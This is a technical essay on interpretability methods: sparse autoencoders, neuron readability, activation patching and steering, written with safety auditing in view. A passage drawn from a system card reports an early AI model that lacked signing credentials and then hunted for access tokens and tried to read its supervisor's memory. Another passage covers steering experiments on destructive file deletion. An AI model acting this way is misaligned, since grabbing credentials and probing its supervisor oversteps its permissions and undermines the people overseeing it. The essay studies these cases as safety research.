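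Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights, and matched similar features across runs. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features across seeds. They found this dependence on the seed in three language models and several SAE designs, though older SAEs that penalise the sum of feature strengths were more stable.

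The other 70% can still be meaningful, since both three-direction dictionaries in the news example describe the activations correctly. But one SAE is a poor basis for saying that a concept is missing. Training several would help, though perhaps less than expected. If a feature had a 30% chance of appearing in any given run, it would be absent from all of five independent runs about 17% of the time (0.7^5 ≈ 0.17). Some features may have a much lower chance of appearing.

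Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, so the networks had learned nothing from text. In the usual tests, descriptions of the features these SAEs found scored about as well as those from SAEs on trained transformers.

A likely reason is that a random network still carries information about its input. The word "Paris" enters as the same list of numbers every time and leaves the random layers as a similar list each time. An SAE can learn a feature for it, and "mentions of Paris" will predict that feature well. This regularity comes from the text, so a high average score can't show that a dictionary has captured anything the model learned. The objection is weaker for features that track properties a random network couldn't compute, such as whether a program contains a bug. Researchers who report description scores should run the same pipeline on a randomised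 copy of the model as a control, which takes fairly little extra work.

### Splitting, absorption and what the SAE leaves out

The news example also shows feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones. An auditor looking for "deception" might find features for flattery, false excuses and bluffing in card games, but none for deception in general. The model could still have a general concept of deception that the SAE has split up, because narrower features let the SAE represent each input with fewer active features. Failing to find a broad feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

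In feature absorption, a broad feature stays in the dictionary but fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with spelling. They found a feature that fired on words beginning with S but not on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" encoded its first letter instead.

The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of a "begins with S" direction and a direction for the word itself. An SAE that represents it with two features is penalized for both. If the SAE instead learns one feature for the sum, it is penalized for only one and reconstructs the word just as well. It can still use the general "begins with S" feature for other words, so it lowers its loss by not activating that feature on "short".

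Absorption is a problem for monitoring because the broad feature still does well on most tests. A feature for words that start with S could catch 99.5% of them, but the words it misses are common or distinctive enough to have their own feature. A "deception" feature could miss one whole kind of lie in the same way.

Some information doesn't reach the dictionary. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, describes what happens when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the residual stream at one layer. With the best SAEs of the time, the model usually predicted text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda replied that the right conversion from loss to computing power is hard to find, so these figures are rough.

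SAE papers often made the damage look smaller by reporting the share of loss "recovered" relative to deleting the activation. If the model's normal loss is 2.0, deleting the activation raises it to 10.0, and the SAE's reconstruction gives 2.4, then the SAE has recovered 95% of the loss. But a rise of 0.4 is large for a language model, since it cuts the typical probability of the correct token by about a third. Bushnaq added that an SAE could capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit. A concept missing from the dictionary may therefore be in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

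Researchers have tried to repair these faults by changing how they train SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues (2025) introduced Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first group of features must reconstruct the activation by itself, then the first and second groups together, and so on. Because the early, general features must reconstruct the activation without the later ones, training pushes them to keep firing on "short". This reduced absorption but made reconstruction slightly worse. Fel and colleagues (2025) addressed the seed problem in image models by requiring each direction to be a mixture of real activations, which made dictionaries more stable between runs.

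Both are improvements, but a stable feature may still be incorrect. Every run might produce a "sanctions" feature because of a rule the researchers imposed, even if the model itself uses only "trade" and "war". In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still list absorption, splitting and instability across seeds as failure modes of SAEs.

### The return to neurons

Neurons avoid part of this problem because nobody has to choose them. The network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' axes would change what the network computes. For example, a function that turns negative numbers into zero maps (1, −1) to (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes 45 degrees counterclockwise, apply the function along the new axes and rotate back, we get (0, 0). The residual stream has no such preferred axes. Ignoring the rescaling step, we can rotate the whole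 stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get the same outputs.

So neurons are units of the model's computation in a sense that SAE features are not. That doesn't mean each neuron has a meaning a person can state, and for years it looked as if most did not. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small one-layer model for interpretability on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron got 0. That same year, an OpenAI project started by Nick Cammarata found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its loosest measure.

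Cammarata, now at Goodfire, reversed this verdict in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay estimates, from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that responds one way when positive and another when negative has two. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

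Much of the early evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which almost no neuron in the last layer could be interpreted. Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural improvements, without changing its size or training data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. The essay also revisits a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now reports that nothing later in the network reads the pieces of the car feature in combination, although researchers, including Cammarata, had assumed that later neurons put them back together.

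Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases where a neuron's responses seem muddled to what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding during training to things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

This is a good explanation of how one neuron came to cover both. It also shows how much the 90% depends on what counts as one job, since someone looking only at the finished neuron might well have counted two unrelated ones. Cammarata acknowledges that the share changes with the threshold for weak activations and with how broadly one defines "one thing". On a closer look at smaller samples, counting only strong activations, the essay puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures nearer 97%. People are good at finding links, however, so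 some of the connections may be spurious. A useful control would be to pair random jobs from two different neurons, present them to judges as one neuron's, and see how often the judges find a connection. If they did so half the time, the 90% would mean much less.

### Objections to the essay

The essay drew praise and sharp criticism. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article, reports criticism from three researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of a leading model's internals that anyone understands at below 0.01%, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes much overall. Cammarata agreed that some readers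 had taken the claims too far, and said that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

Potts's complaint is somewhat weaker than it was in October, because Tigges and colleagues have since published measurements on a related model. Hilton's still applies. Understanding has no agreed unit of measurement, so 0.01% is probably best read as "almost nothing". It doesn't contradict the 90%, because a researcher could have a correct label for nearly every neuron and still be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer.

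inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, gives an idea of how big that second job is. inneratom-ai took the 2.9% rise in loss that Tigges and colleagues had accepted and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for every token to stay within it. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. The number also grew, by between 1.4 and 6.1 times, in the three other families inneratom-ai tested in which every token passes through every MLP.

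A person can't read an explanation that covers 286,000 active neurons for one token, however clear each label is. inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% makes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B look a little sparser than it is, because Goodfire didn't touch the one shared MLP that runs on every token. When that MLP is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, though 12% is enough if all the neurons are ranked together. These results concern how many neurons matter and don't test the claim that 90% have one job. inneratom-ai is working on a labelling study of that claim.

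### Judging a neuron by what it adds

Shone and Dunlap defend neurons on different grounds. They answer three objections: that a neuron fires on unrelated inputs, that the way a model represents a concept changes from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons. They do this mainly by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. They tested their answers by switching neurons off or moving neuron outputs to other layers.

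In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure isn't comparable to Cammarata's, because it counts what a neuron adds rather than what it fires on. The "John" neuron counts as clean here because it adds one name, although it fires on two unrelated subjects. The measure also looks at one occasion at a time, so a neuron that added one concept on one prompt and a different concept on another would pass. Both studies suggest that neurons are cleaner than researchers had thought, but neither confirms the other's figure.

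On the second objection, Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers can compare neurons in different layers directly. They partly concede the third objection, because making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still follow how the model recalls it. But someone who deletes only the few most obvious neurons for a dangerous fact will probably leave the fact in place.

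The dispute may arise partly because people are discussing different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models at or near full capacity to overlap features in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons. The stream has far fewer dimensions than the network has neurons, so it needs more compression, and overlap everywhere would cause too much noise. If that is right, Cammarata can be right about neurons while SAE researchers are right that features in the stream need separating.

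There is also evidence against treating neurons as the model's units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The principal components gave explanations that were more complete and easier to interpret. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, and Cammarata argues that old architectures were messy, so this result may have little bearing on current language models.

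A single label may not describe everything a direction does. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it was applied. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards their own task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained these vectors specifically to behave this way, so ordinary directions may be more consistent. But a neuron also adds its vector at different strengths, while other neurons add theirs, so researchers need to check a label over the whole range of strengths and in combination with the neurons that usually fire at the same time.

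### What readable neurons would change for a certificate

If the optimists are right, auditing gets easier. Two auditors would be looking at the same neurons, so one could check the other's finding without accounting for seeds or dictionary size. There would be no reconstruction error, because they would be studying the model itself. The list of neurons is finite, and AI agents can go through all of it. Researchers could follow a computation from neuron to neuron, as Arora and colleagues already do when tracing circuits.

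None of this yet supports a claim that a model has no hidden goal. The Llama model from the earlier unlearning experiments has 460,000 neurons, and therefore 920,000 poles. If 2–4% of the poles in such a model were not understood, that would be roughly 18,000 to 37,000 poles. Neurons that are understood individually could also produce a behaviour jointly, and the model has over 100 billion pairs of neurons, before counting larger groups. The attention parts of the network also need to be explained separately.

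Labeling features clearly doesn't make the connections between them clear. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that even a perfect set of features would have to communicate through the residual stream, which doesn't have room to keep every connection separate. So two features can have a strong connection in the weights that is useless or even harmful to the model's predictions. Anthropic's researchers had found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that never fired together across millions of tokens. They suspected that these were only interference, so for the new paper they trained a one-layer transformer in which they could measure what such connections do.

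Neurons also connect through the residual stream, so the same difficulty probably applies to them. Suppose an auditor finds a strong connection from a neuron for "the user has left" to a neuron for "delete the logs". The auditor can't tell from the weights alone whether the connection is part of a plan or a side effect of many neurons sharing the stream. If the two neurons never fire together on ordinary text, testing more ordinary text won't settle the question. The auditor has to find an input that activates both, or show that no such input exists.

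## Testing causes by ablation and activation patching

An accurate label shows when a feature fires, and a strong weight shows that two neurons are connected, but neither shows that the model's answer depends on that feature or connection. To test that, researchers change an activation while the model runs and see how the output changes. This gives evidence from intervention, the second rung of Pearl's ladder, rather than from association, the first. Researchers worked out most of the method, and found most of its problems, on GPT-2 models between 2022 and 2024. By 2026 Anthropic was using similar experiments to investigate bad behaviour by Claude Mythos Preview, its most advanced model at the time.

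### An experiment from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know which part of a model supplies the city when the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs of the model: clean, corrupted and patched. The steps, including preparation, are as follows.

1. Choose two prompts that differ only in the property of interest, with the same number of tokens so that positions line up. Here the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in".
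2. Choose a component, such as the output of one layer's MLP at the last token of the landmark's name.
3. Choose a metric. A common one is the logit difference, which here is the model's raw score (logit) for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome".
4. Run the model on the clean prompt, record the metric and save the component's activation.
5. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the metric.
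6. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the component's activation with the saved one. Let everything after it run as usual and record the metric.
7. Compare the three results, then repeat for other prompt pairs and other components.

Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. In the clean run "Paris" is then about 55 times as probable as "Rome" (e^4 ≈ 55), and in the corrupted run "Rome" is about 7 times as probable as "Paris". The recovered fraction puts the patched run on a scale between them:

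recovered fraction = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 − (−2.0)) / (4.0 − (−2.0)) = 4.5 / 6.0 = 0.75

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the whole difference. The fraction can also fall below 0 or exceed 1.

The recovered fractions for different components don't have to add up to 1, so a fraction of 0.75 doesn't mean that a component is responsible for three quarters of the model's behavior on the task. A component late in the network carries the results of everything before it. If we copied the whole residual stream at the final token after the last layer, the recovered fraction would be 1 on any task, because the copied numbers already contain the answer.

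*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) makes the same point with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", even though the neuron could not have fired on the clean prompt without the head.

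### What the prompts vary

A patch can only reveal components that behave differently on the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda start from "The Colosseum is in" and vary the other prompt. Using an Italian translation locates where the model tracks the language, and using "The Louvre is in" locates where it handles the landmark. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" locates where it works out which fact is needed to complete the sentence. A component that recognises that the answer should be a place might matter in all these prompts but show no effect when the researcher only swaps landmarks.

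This is a bigger problem for the behaviours that safety researchers study. It is easy to swap one landmark for another in a prompt, but hard to write an honest report and a deceptive one that differ in nothing else. If the deceptive reports are also longer or more apologetic, a patch may transfer those traits along with the deception.

### Which way to patch

The procedure above copies clean activations into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. It tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run, which they call noising, tests whether the component is needed to maintain the behaviour. The two tests can give opposite results.

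A behaviour might depend on two components, A and B. In one network, either component is enough to produce it, while another network needs both.

| Experiment | Either component suffices | Both components needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, corrupt A only | Behaviour remains | Behaviour disappears |
| Clean run, corrupt B only | Behaviour remains | Behaviour disappears |
| Clean run, corrupt A and B | Behaviour disappears | Behaviour disappears |
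| Corrupted run, restore A only | Behaviour returns | Behaviour stays absent |
| Corrupted run, restore B only | Behaviour returns | Behaviour stays absent |

A researcher who removes one component at a time from the first network will see no effect, so neither component will appear to matter. If they instead restore one at a time, they will find both, each with a recovered fraction of 1. In the second network, they will find both by removing components singly and neither by restoring them singly. Researchers don't know in advance which kind of network they have, so it makes sense to patch in both directions.

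Even that isn't enough if, for instance, a behaviour needs any two of three components. Testing groups of components would reveal this, but the number of groups grows quickly. A set of 100 components has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

### What to put in place of the activation

Ablation doesn't need a matched prompt, but the researcher has to choose between zero, the average and a value from some other text (resampling).

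Suppose a component outputs 11 for landmarks in Paris and 9 for landmarks in Rome, and the next part of the network subtracts 10 and uses the sign of the result. The result is normally +1 or −1. Setting the component to zero gives −10, which is far outside that range and could disrupt all later computation. The damage would show that the network relies on the constant 10, which has nothing to do with cities. Setting the component to its average, 10, keeps the constant and removes the information about the city. But the component never outputs 10 on its own, so the average may also cause unusual behavior. A resampled value will be 9 or 11, both of which the component normally outputs.

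Heimersheim and Nanda consider replacing an activation with its average slightly more principled than replacing it with zero, since zero usually has no special meaning for an activation. This objection mostly doesn't apply to a neuron that is off on most text, because zero is an ordinary value for it. In most situations they recommend patching in activations from a matched prompt instead, because this changes one property while holding others fixed and tends to keep activations closer to normal. I expect researchers to keep using zero and average ablation because they work when nobody can write a matched prompt.

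### Which metric to use

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, and Zhang and Nanda also recommend it. One reason is that components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a component can easily shift a logit difference by a fixed amount. The effect of that shift on the probability depends on the starting logit difference. With only two possible answers, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 raises the probability of "Paris" from 27% to 73%. The same increase from −6 to −4 raises it only from 0.2% to 1.8%.

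Accuracy is an even cruder metric. If the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" starts at −5 and three components each add 2, the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris" only when the third is added. That component gets all the credit, though all three contributed equally. Zhang and Nanda also found that probability can miss components that make the model's performance worse, because the right answer's probability has little room to fall when it is already near zero.

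The logit difference can mislead too. Suppose a patch in the landmark experiment damages the model so that it gives both cities the same score. The logit difference goes from −2.0 to 0, and the recovered fraction is 2.0 / 6.0 = 0.33, although the patch carried no information about Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each answer's score separately, which would show that the score for "Rome" had fallen and the score for "Paris" hadn't risen. They also suggest computing several metrics, since this takes little compute compared with running the model.

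The scores of two words are rarely enough to measure a complex behaviour. If a researcher measured refusal by the score of "Sorry" as the first word of the reply, a patch that made the model start its refusals with "Unfortunately" would appear to stop it refusing. Researchers can instead let the model write whole replies and have people or another model judge them, but this is slower and adds the judge's errors.

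### Backup components

The case where either component suffices occurs in real models, including in the indirect-object circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands over some milk, the model can fill in "Mary" as the recipient. The circuit includes name mover heads, which are attention heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers ablated one, a backup head that normally contributes little started copying the name instead.

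In 2023 McGrath and colleagues named this kind of self-repair the Hydra effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, McGrath's team found that the backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. So if a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference, the backup might restore 1.4 after the head is ablated, and the total would fall by only 0.6. Ablation would still show an effect, but the head would look less than a third as important as it is.

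Researchers can detect this by measuring the head's effect in two ways. Ordinary ablation measures the total effect, because every later component can respond to the change. Path patching changes only what one chosen target receives from the head, so targeting the output measures the direct effect while leaving the later components as they were. In this example the direct effect is 2.0 and the total effect is 0.6. A gap like this doesn't prove that there is a backup, because a later component may always have been damping the head's signal. To distinguish the two, researchers have to check whether some later component adds more to the answer after the ablation than before.

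If ablating a suspected "deception" component leaves the rate of deception unchanged, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the component plays no role in deception. The component may be irrelevant, or another component may be compensating for its loss. A developer who deletes a component to make a model safer could make a similar mistake by testing only whether the component is gone, since other components may still produce the unsafe behavior.

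### Activations outside their normal range

In 2022, Meng and colleagues looked for where a model stores factual knowledge. They corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", and their results pointed to MLPs in the early-middle layers. Zhang and Nanda checked whether replacing the subject with a similar one would identify the same layers.

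An experiment on GPT-2 XL used 145 pairs of prompts and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The effect of restoring layers peaked clearly around layer 16 when the subject was corrupted with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable when the subject was swapped for another. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the model's usual mechanisms instead of just removing a fact. Part of their evidence is an attention head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that normally helps with the "Mary and John" task by detecting that a name has appeared twice. In the noise experiments, this head seemed to make performance worse. But the noise had largely erased its usual attention pattern, so the experiment was scoring a head that no longer worked normally.

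They call this evidence tentative and don't claim that the results from noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave sharper peaks than noise. But if the location changes with the type of corruption, the experiments haven't yet shown where the model stores anything.

Swapping the subject of a prompt still gives real text, so the corrupted run is normal. The patched run may still be odd, because it combines some activations from a Paris sentence with the rest from a Rome sentence. Every activation can be within its usual range even if the model has never produced that combination. Comparing the patched activations with the normal spread one at a time will miss this, so a researcher should also check how components behave together, for example by looking at where the later attention heads get their information.

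### The subspace patching illusion

Patching a whole MLP layer transfers all the information in the layer's activation. To transfer only one property, researchers can patch a single direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. They often find the direction with distributed alignment search, a training method that adjusts the direction until patching along it changes the output as desired.

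*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can work even when the model doesn't normally use that direction. Its smallest example is a network with three hidden units that outputs whatever number it receives. The network copies the input to units 1 and 3 and leaves unit 2 at zero. The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so unit 3 carries the signal. Unit 1 has no effect on the output, and unit 2 would have one only if a patch made it nonzero.

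For an input of 1 the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Suppose we patch from the second run into the first along a direction that mixes units 1 and 2 equally. The runs differ along this direction only because unit 1 differs, but the patch spreads the difference over both units, adding 2 to each to give (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, even though unit 3, which normally carries the input to the output, still holds 1.

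The misleading direction combines one half that varies with the input but has no effect on the output with another that could affect the output but doesn't vary. Patching along this direction uses the variation in the first half to change the second, which activates a normally inactive path to the output. This violates one of the assumptions that Lin and Liu want authors to state, that the patch doesn't activate a parallel circuit.

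In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons that write to a stream of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations have no effect on what the layer adds to the stream. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in one MLP layer to carry the order of the two names in the "Mary and John" task. They measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, with 100% meaning that the model preferred neither name.

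Patching along the direction gave an effect of 46.7%, while patching the whole layer gave −8%. The direction seemed to have a far larger effect than the layer containing it, which is a good reason to be suspicious. Removing the portion of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. The same check on a direction trained in the residual stream, where earlier work had suggested the name order is actually carried, reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

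### The reply to Makelov

Wu, Geiger and others, some of whom had developed the training method, objected to the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), they argue that inputs naturally cause variation in directions that later weights ignore, so a good explanation may include such directions. In their view, Makelov and colleagues discovered a fact about the network's geometry.

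They also argue that the check rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, they split the direction for unit 3, (0, 0, 1), into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the direction for unit 3, the only one that everyone accepts.

This counterexample is weaker than it looks, because the figure of 1.8 comes from using the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale the remainder to length 1, which makes the patched output 5 and preserves the whole effect. A footnote in the reply states that rescaling would make the problem worse, but in this network rescaling removes the problem. However, the misleading direction also passes the rescaled check. The network has only one output, so once we remove the part of a direction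 that doesn't affect the output, the remainder always lies along the same line. The three-unit network therefore illustrates the illusion well but can't be used to test whether the check works.

Wu and colleagues make a stronger case about the experiments. Patching the direction in the MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch can halve the logit difference without mattering, for example by moving the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. But this patch cut an average logit difference of about 3.5 by nearly half, a much larger shift than in their example. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so three with an effect of this size would change the answer. Still, changing 4.2% of answers is weak evidence that a layer holds the name order, and neither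 side claims that it does.

A second experiment, on factual recall, was weaker because Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that this training could simply find a direction that makes the model return the target answer. Directions trained on many facts and tested on new ones would have been more convincing.

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on what the direction is for. If a path the model doesn't normally use works reliably, it can be used to control the model, but it can't explain how the model normally reaches its answer. An auditor who trains a direction until it switches deception on and off needs that explanation, and so has to show that the direction already carries the difference between honest and deceptive runs without any intervention.

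### Finding a fact and editing it

After locating a fact by patching, Meng and colleagues changed it by making a small edit to the MLP's weights at that location. The edit is "rank-one": it responds to a single pattern in the layer's input and adds a single vector to the layer's output. If the pattern stands for the Eiffel Tower and the vector favours "Rome", the edited model will output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

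In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues found that successfully editing a fact at some location in a model doesn't confirm that the fact was stored there. As Makelov and colleagues summarise the result, such edits can work in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. They show that patching along a single direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights. An edit can therefore permanently open a path from the subject to a new answer, as the misleading patch does for one run. This can work even in a layer that never held the old fact, as long as the layer receives information about the subject and can influence the output.

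They also cite studies from 2023 in which editing one fact often failed to change others that follow from it. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also change its directions for getting there. If the edit only bypasses the old fact for one kind of question, the model may still use that fact to answer others. This is a serious concern for anyone who edits a model to remove dangerous knowledge, and the unlearned models that kept their knowledge of cybersecurity suggest it is realistic.

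### Steering a model by a feature's label

Steering is convenient because it needs no matched prompt, but the researcher has to choose how much of a direction to add, and the amount can easily exceed anything the model produces on its own.

A probe can find a direction that predicts a behaviour accurately but doesn't reliably change it when used for steering. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Tan and colleagues (2024) as an example. Wu and colleagues cite a similar finding from 2023 that neurons whose activations closely tracked a concept had little or no effect on tasks that used it. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues recommend testing steering vectors at several strengths and on paraphrased prompts, checking for side effects, and comparing them with random directions.

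Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's testing, describes a more unusual problem: a feature had a strong effect, but its label was misleading about what that effect would be. A user had asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model didn't have the credentials to sign it and reported this. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for access tokens, read the code that handled credentials, and finally tried to extract tokens from the memory of the program supervising it.

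An SAE feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" fired repeatedly during this episode and peaked when the model proposed using low-level tools to read the supervisor's memory. One might expect adding more of this feature to make the model more reckless and subtracting it to make the model safer.

The researchers restarted the model from this transcript many times, adding or subtracting the feature's direction at every token. Subtracting it reduced the search for credentials, and the model went on with the task by ordinary means. But adding a moderate amount also strongly reduced the search. In many of these runs, the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused to continue.

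According to a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, blocking features for security risks and unsafe code made the model more aggressive. The credential experiment shows the reverse, since subtracting the feature made the model search less. The system card does report that features of this kind suppress bad behaviour in some contexts and encourage it in others, so removing one where it suppresses bad behaviour could well make the model behave worse.

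Anthropic's explanation is that the feature both represents the risky action and carries a negative judgement of it, so a small increase in the feature makes the action more salient, while a large increase triggers refusal. In some other settings, the researchers saw moderate steering increase the bad behaviour and stronger steering reduce it.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that without steering, the model considers the risky search in 60% of runs and refuses in a tenth of those, so it searches in 54% of runs. With mild steering, it considers the search in 90% and refuses in a fifth of those, so it searches in 72%. With strong steering, it considers the search in every run but refuses in 95%, so it searches in 5%. Strengthening the feature makes the model more likely both to consider the search and to refuse it, and whether it searches more or less often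 depends on which effect grows faster.

No one could have predicted this from the label, which was based on the texts where the feature fires. A model may produce risky code on some of those texts and warn against it on others. Predicting the sign of the effect requires knowing what later components do with the feature at each strength and in that context.

There is some evidence for both roles. The rise in refusals is hard to explain as general damage, and the researchers report that it appeared at strengths well below those that made outputs incoherent. They also found that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". The similarity was only 0.13 on a scale where 1 means identical, but two random directions in thousands of dimensions would usually be much closer to 0.

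I find the result for subtraction less clear. A search for credentials takes many steps, and almost any strong change to the activations might interrupt it. Subtracting a random direction at the same strength would be a useful comparison. Anthropic used control directions elsewhere in the system card, when it suppressed signs that the model recognised a test. One came from pairs of sentences like "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

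Subtracting a feature also differs from ablating it. An SAE feature's strength is never negative, so ablation removes the feature where it is active and changes nothing elsewhere. Steering subtracts the same amount at every token, including those where the feature was off. This can produce activations the model would never have on its own, so "suppressing the feature" describes it only loosely.

### Calm models and destructive actions

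Anthropic ran a broader experiment on destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission or overwriting a colleague's work. The researchers cut off real transcripts just before the destructive step, let an earlier version of the model continue, and counted how often it went ahead. They repeated this while steering the model with many different directions.

Adding directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common. Adding directions for frustration, paranoia, or personality traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" made them less common. The model deliberated less often with the calming directions and spent more time on the risks with those for frustration or caution.

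Here the researchers also had evidence from runs without steering. Positive emotion directions were more active before a destructive step than before a pause for thought, and negative and cautious directions were less active. The team tried many directions, so some would have seemed to work by luck, but the agreement between steered and unsteered runs makes luck a less likely explanation for this result. It also makes it less likely that steering merely triggered a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

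The "cautious" steering vector had the effect its label suggests, but the "peaceful" vector did not have the effect expected by anyone who assumed that a calm model would be careful. A safety team that chose steering vectors by name alone might have made the model more dangerous.

Anthropic also compared versions of the model and found that the causal effects of individual features often shifted during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This made it hard to explain changes in behaviour by changes in how active a feature was. It also means that researchers have to retest steering results on each new version.

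### How far an intervention result reaches

Joshi and colleagues hold that an intervention supports a claim about the effect of a particular edit on a particular metric over a set of prompts. In the credential case, the edit was adding or subtracting one direction at every token. The metrics were the refusal rate and how often another language model judged that the search had continued. The edit was tested on a single transcript.

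That last limit is easy to miss because the system card gives 95% confidence intervals, which describe the variation among repeated continuations of the same transcript. Ten thousand continuations would make the intervals very narrow but would not show what the feature does when a different user asks for something else. To learn that, researchers would have to collect more transcripts and count each transcript, rather than each continuation, as one observation.

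## Checking an explanation of a whole circuit

Steering or ablating one component shows how that component affects the output, but not how the model produces a whole behaviour. To explain the whole behaviour, researchers make circuit claims, in which they identify the components involved and usually describe the role of each. They can be right about the components but wrong about the roles, so each part of the claim needs its own tests.

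### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described the most studied circuit in a language model, the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small. A simple algorithm can supply "Mary" in the sentences about Mary and John. It lists the names so far, drops any name that has appeared twice, and outputs the one that is left.

The researchers began at the output and worked backwards with path patching. They first found the name mover heads, which copy a name to the end of the sentence. They then looked for what makes these heads copy Mary, and found a second group that turns the name movers' attention away from John. That group relies on earlier heads that detect the second appearance of John's name. The finished circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, including the backup heads and some heads that make the right answer less likely.

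### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers measure faithfulness by ablating everything outside the circuit and comparing the result with the normal model. Wang and colleagues replaced each outside head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the average contained no information about which name was repeated. The logit difference between the right and wrong names fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it. But the circuit's 26 heads don't account for that 87% on their own, because the team left every MLP running, and the model fails at the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are ablated.

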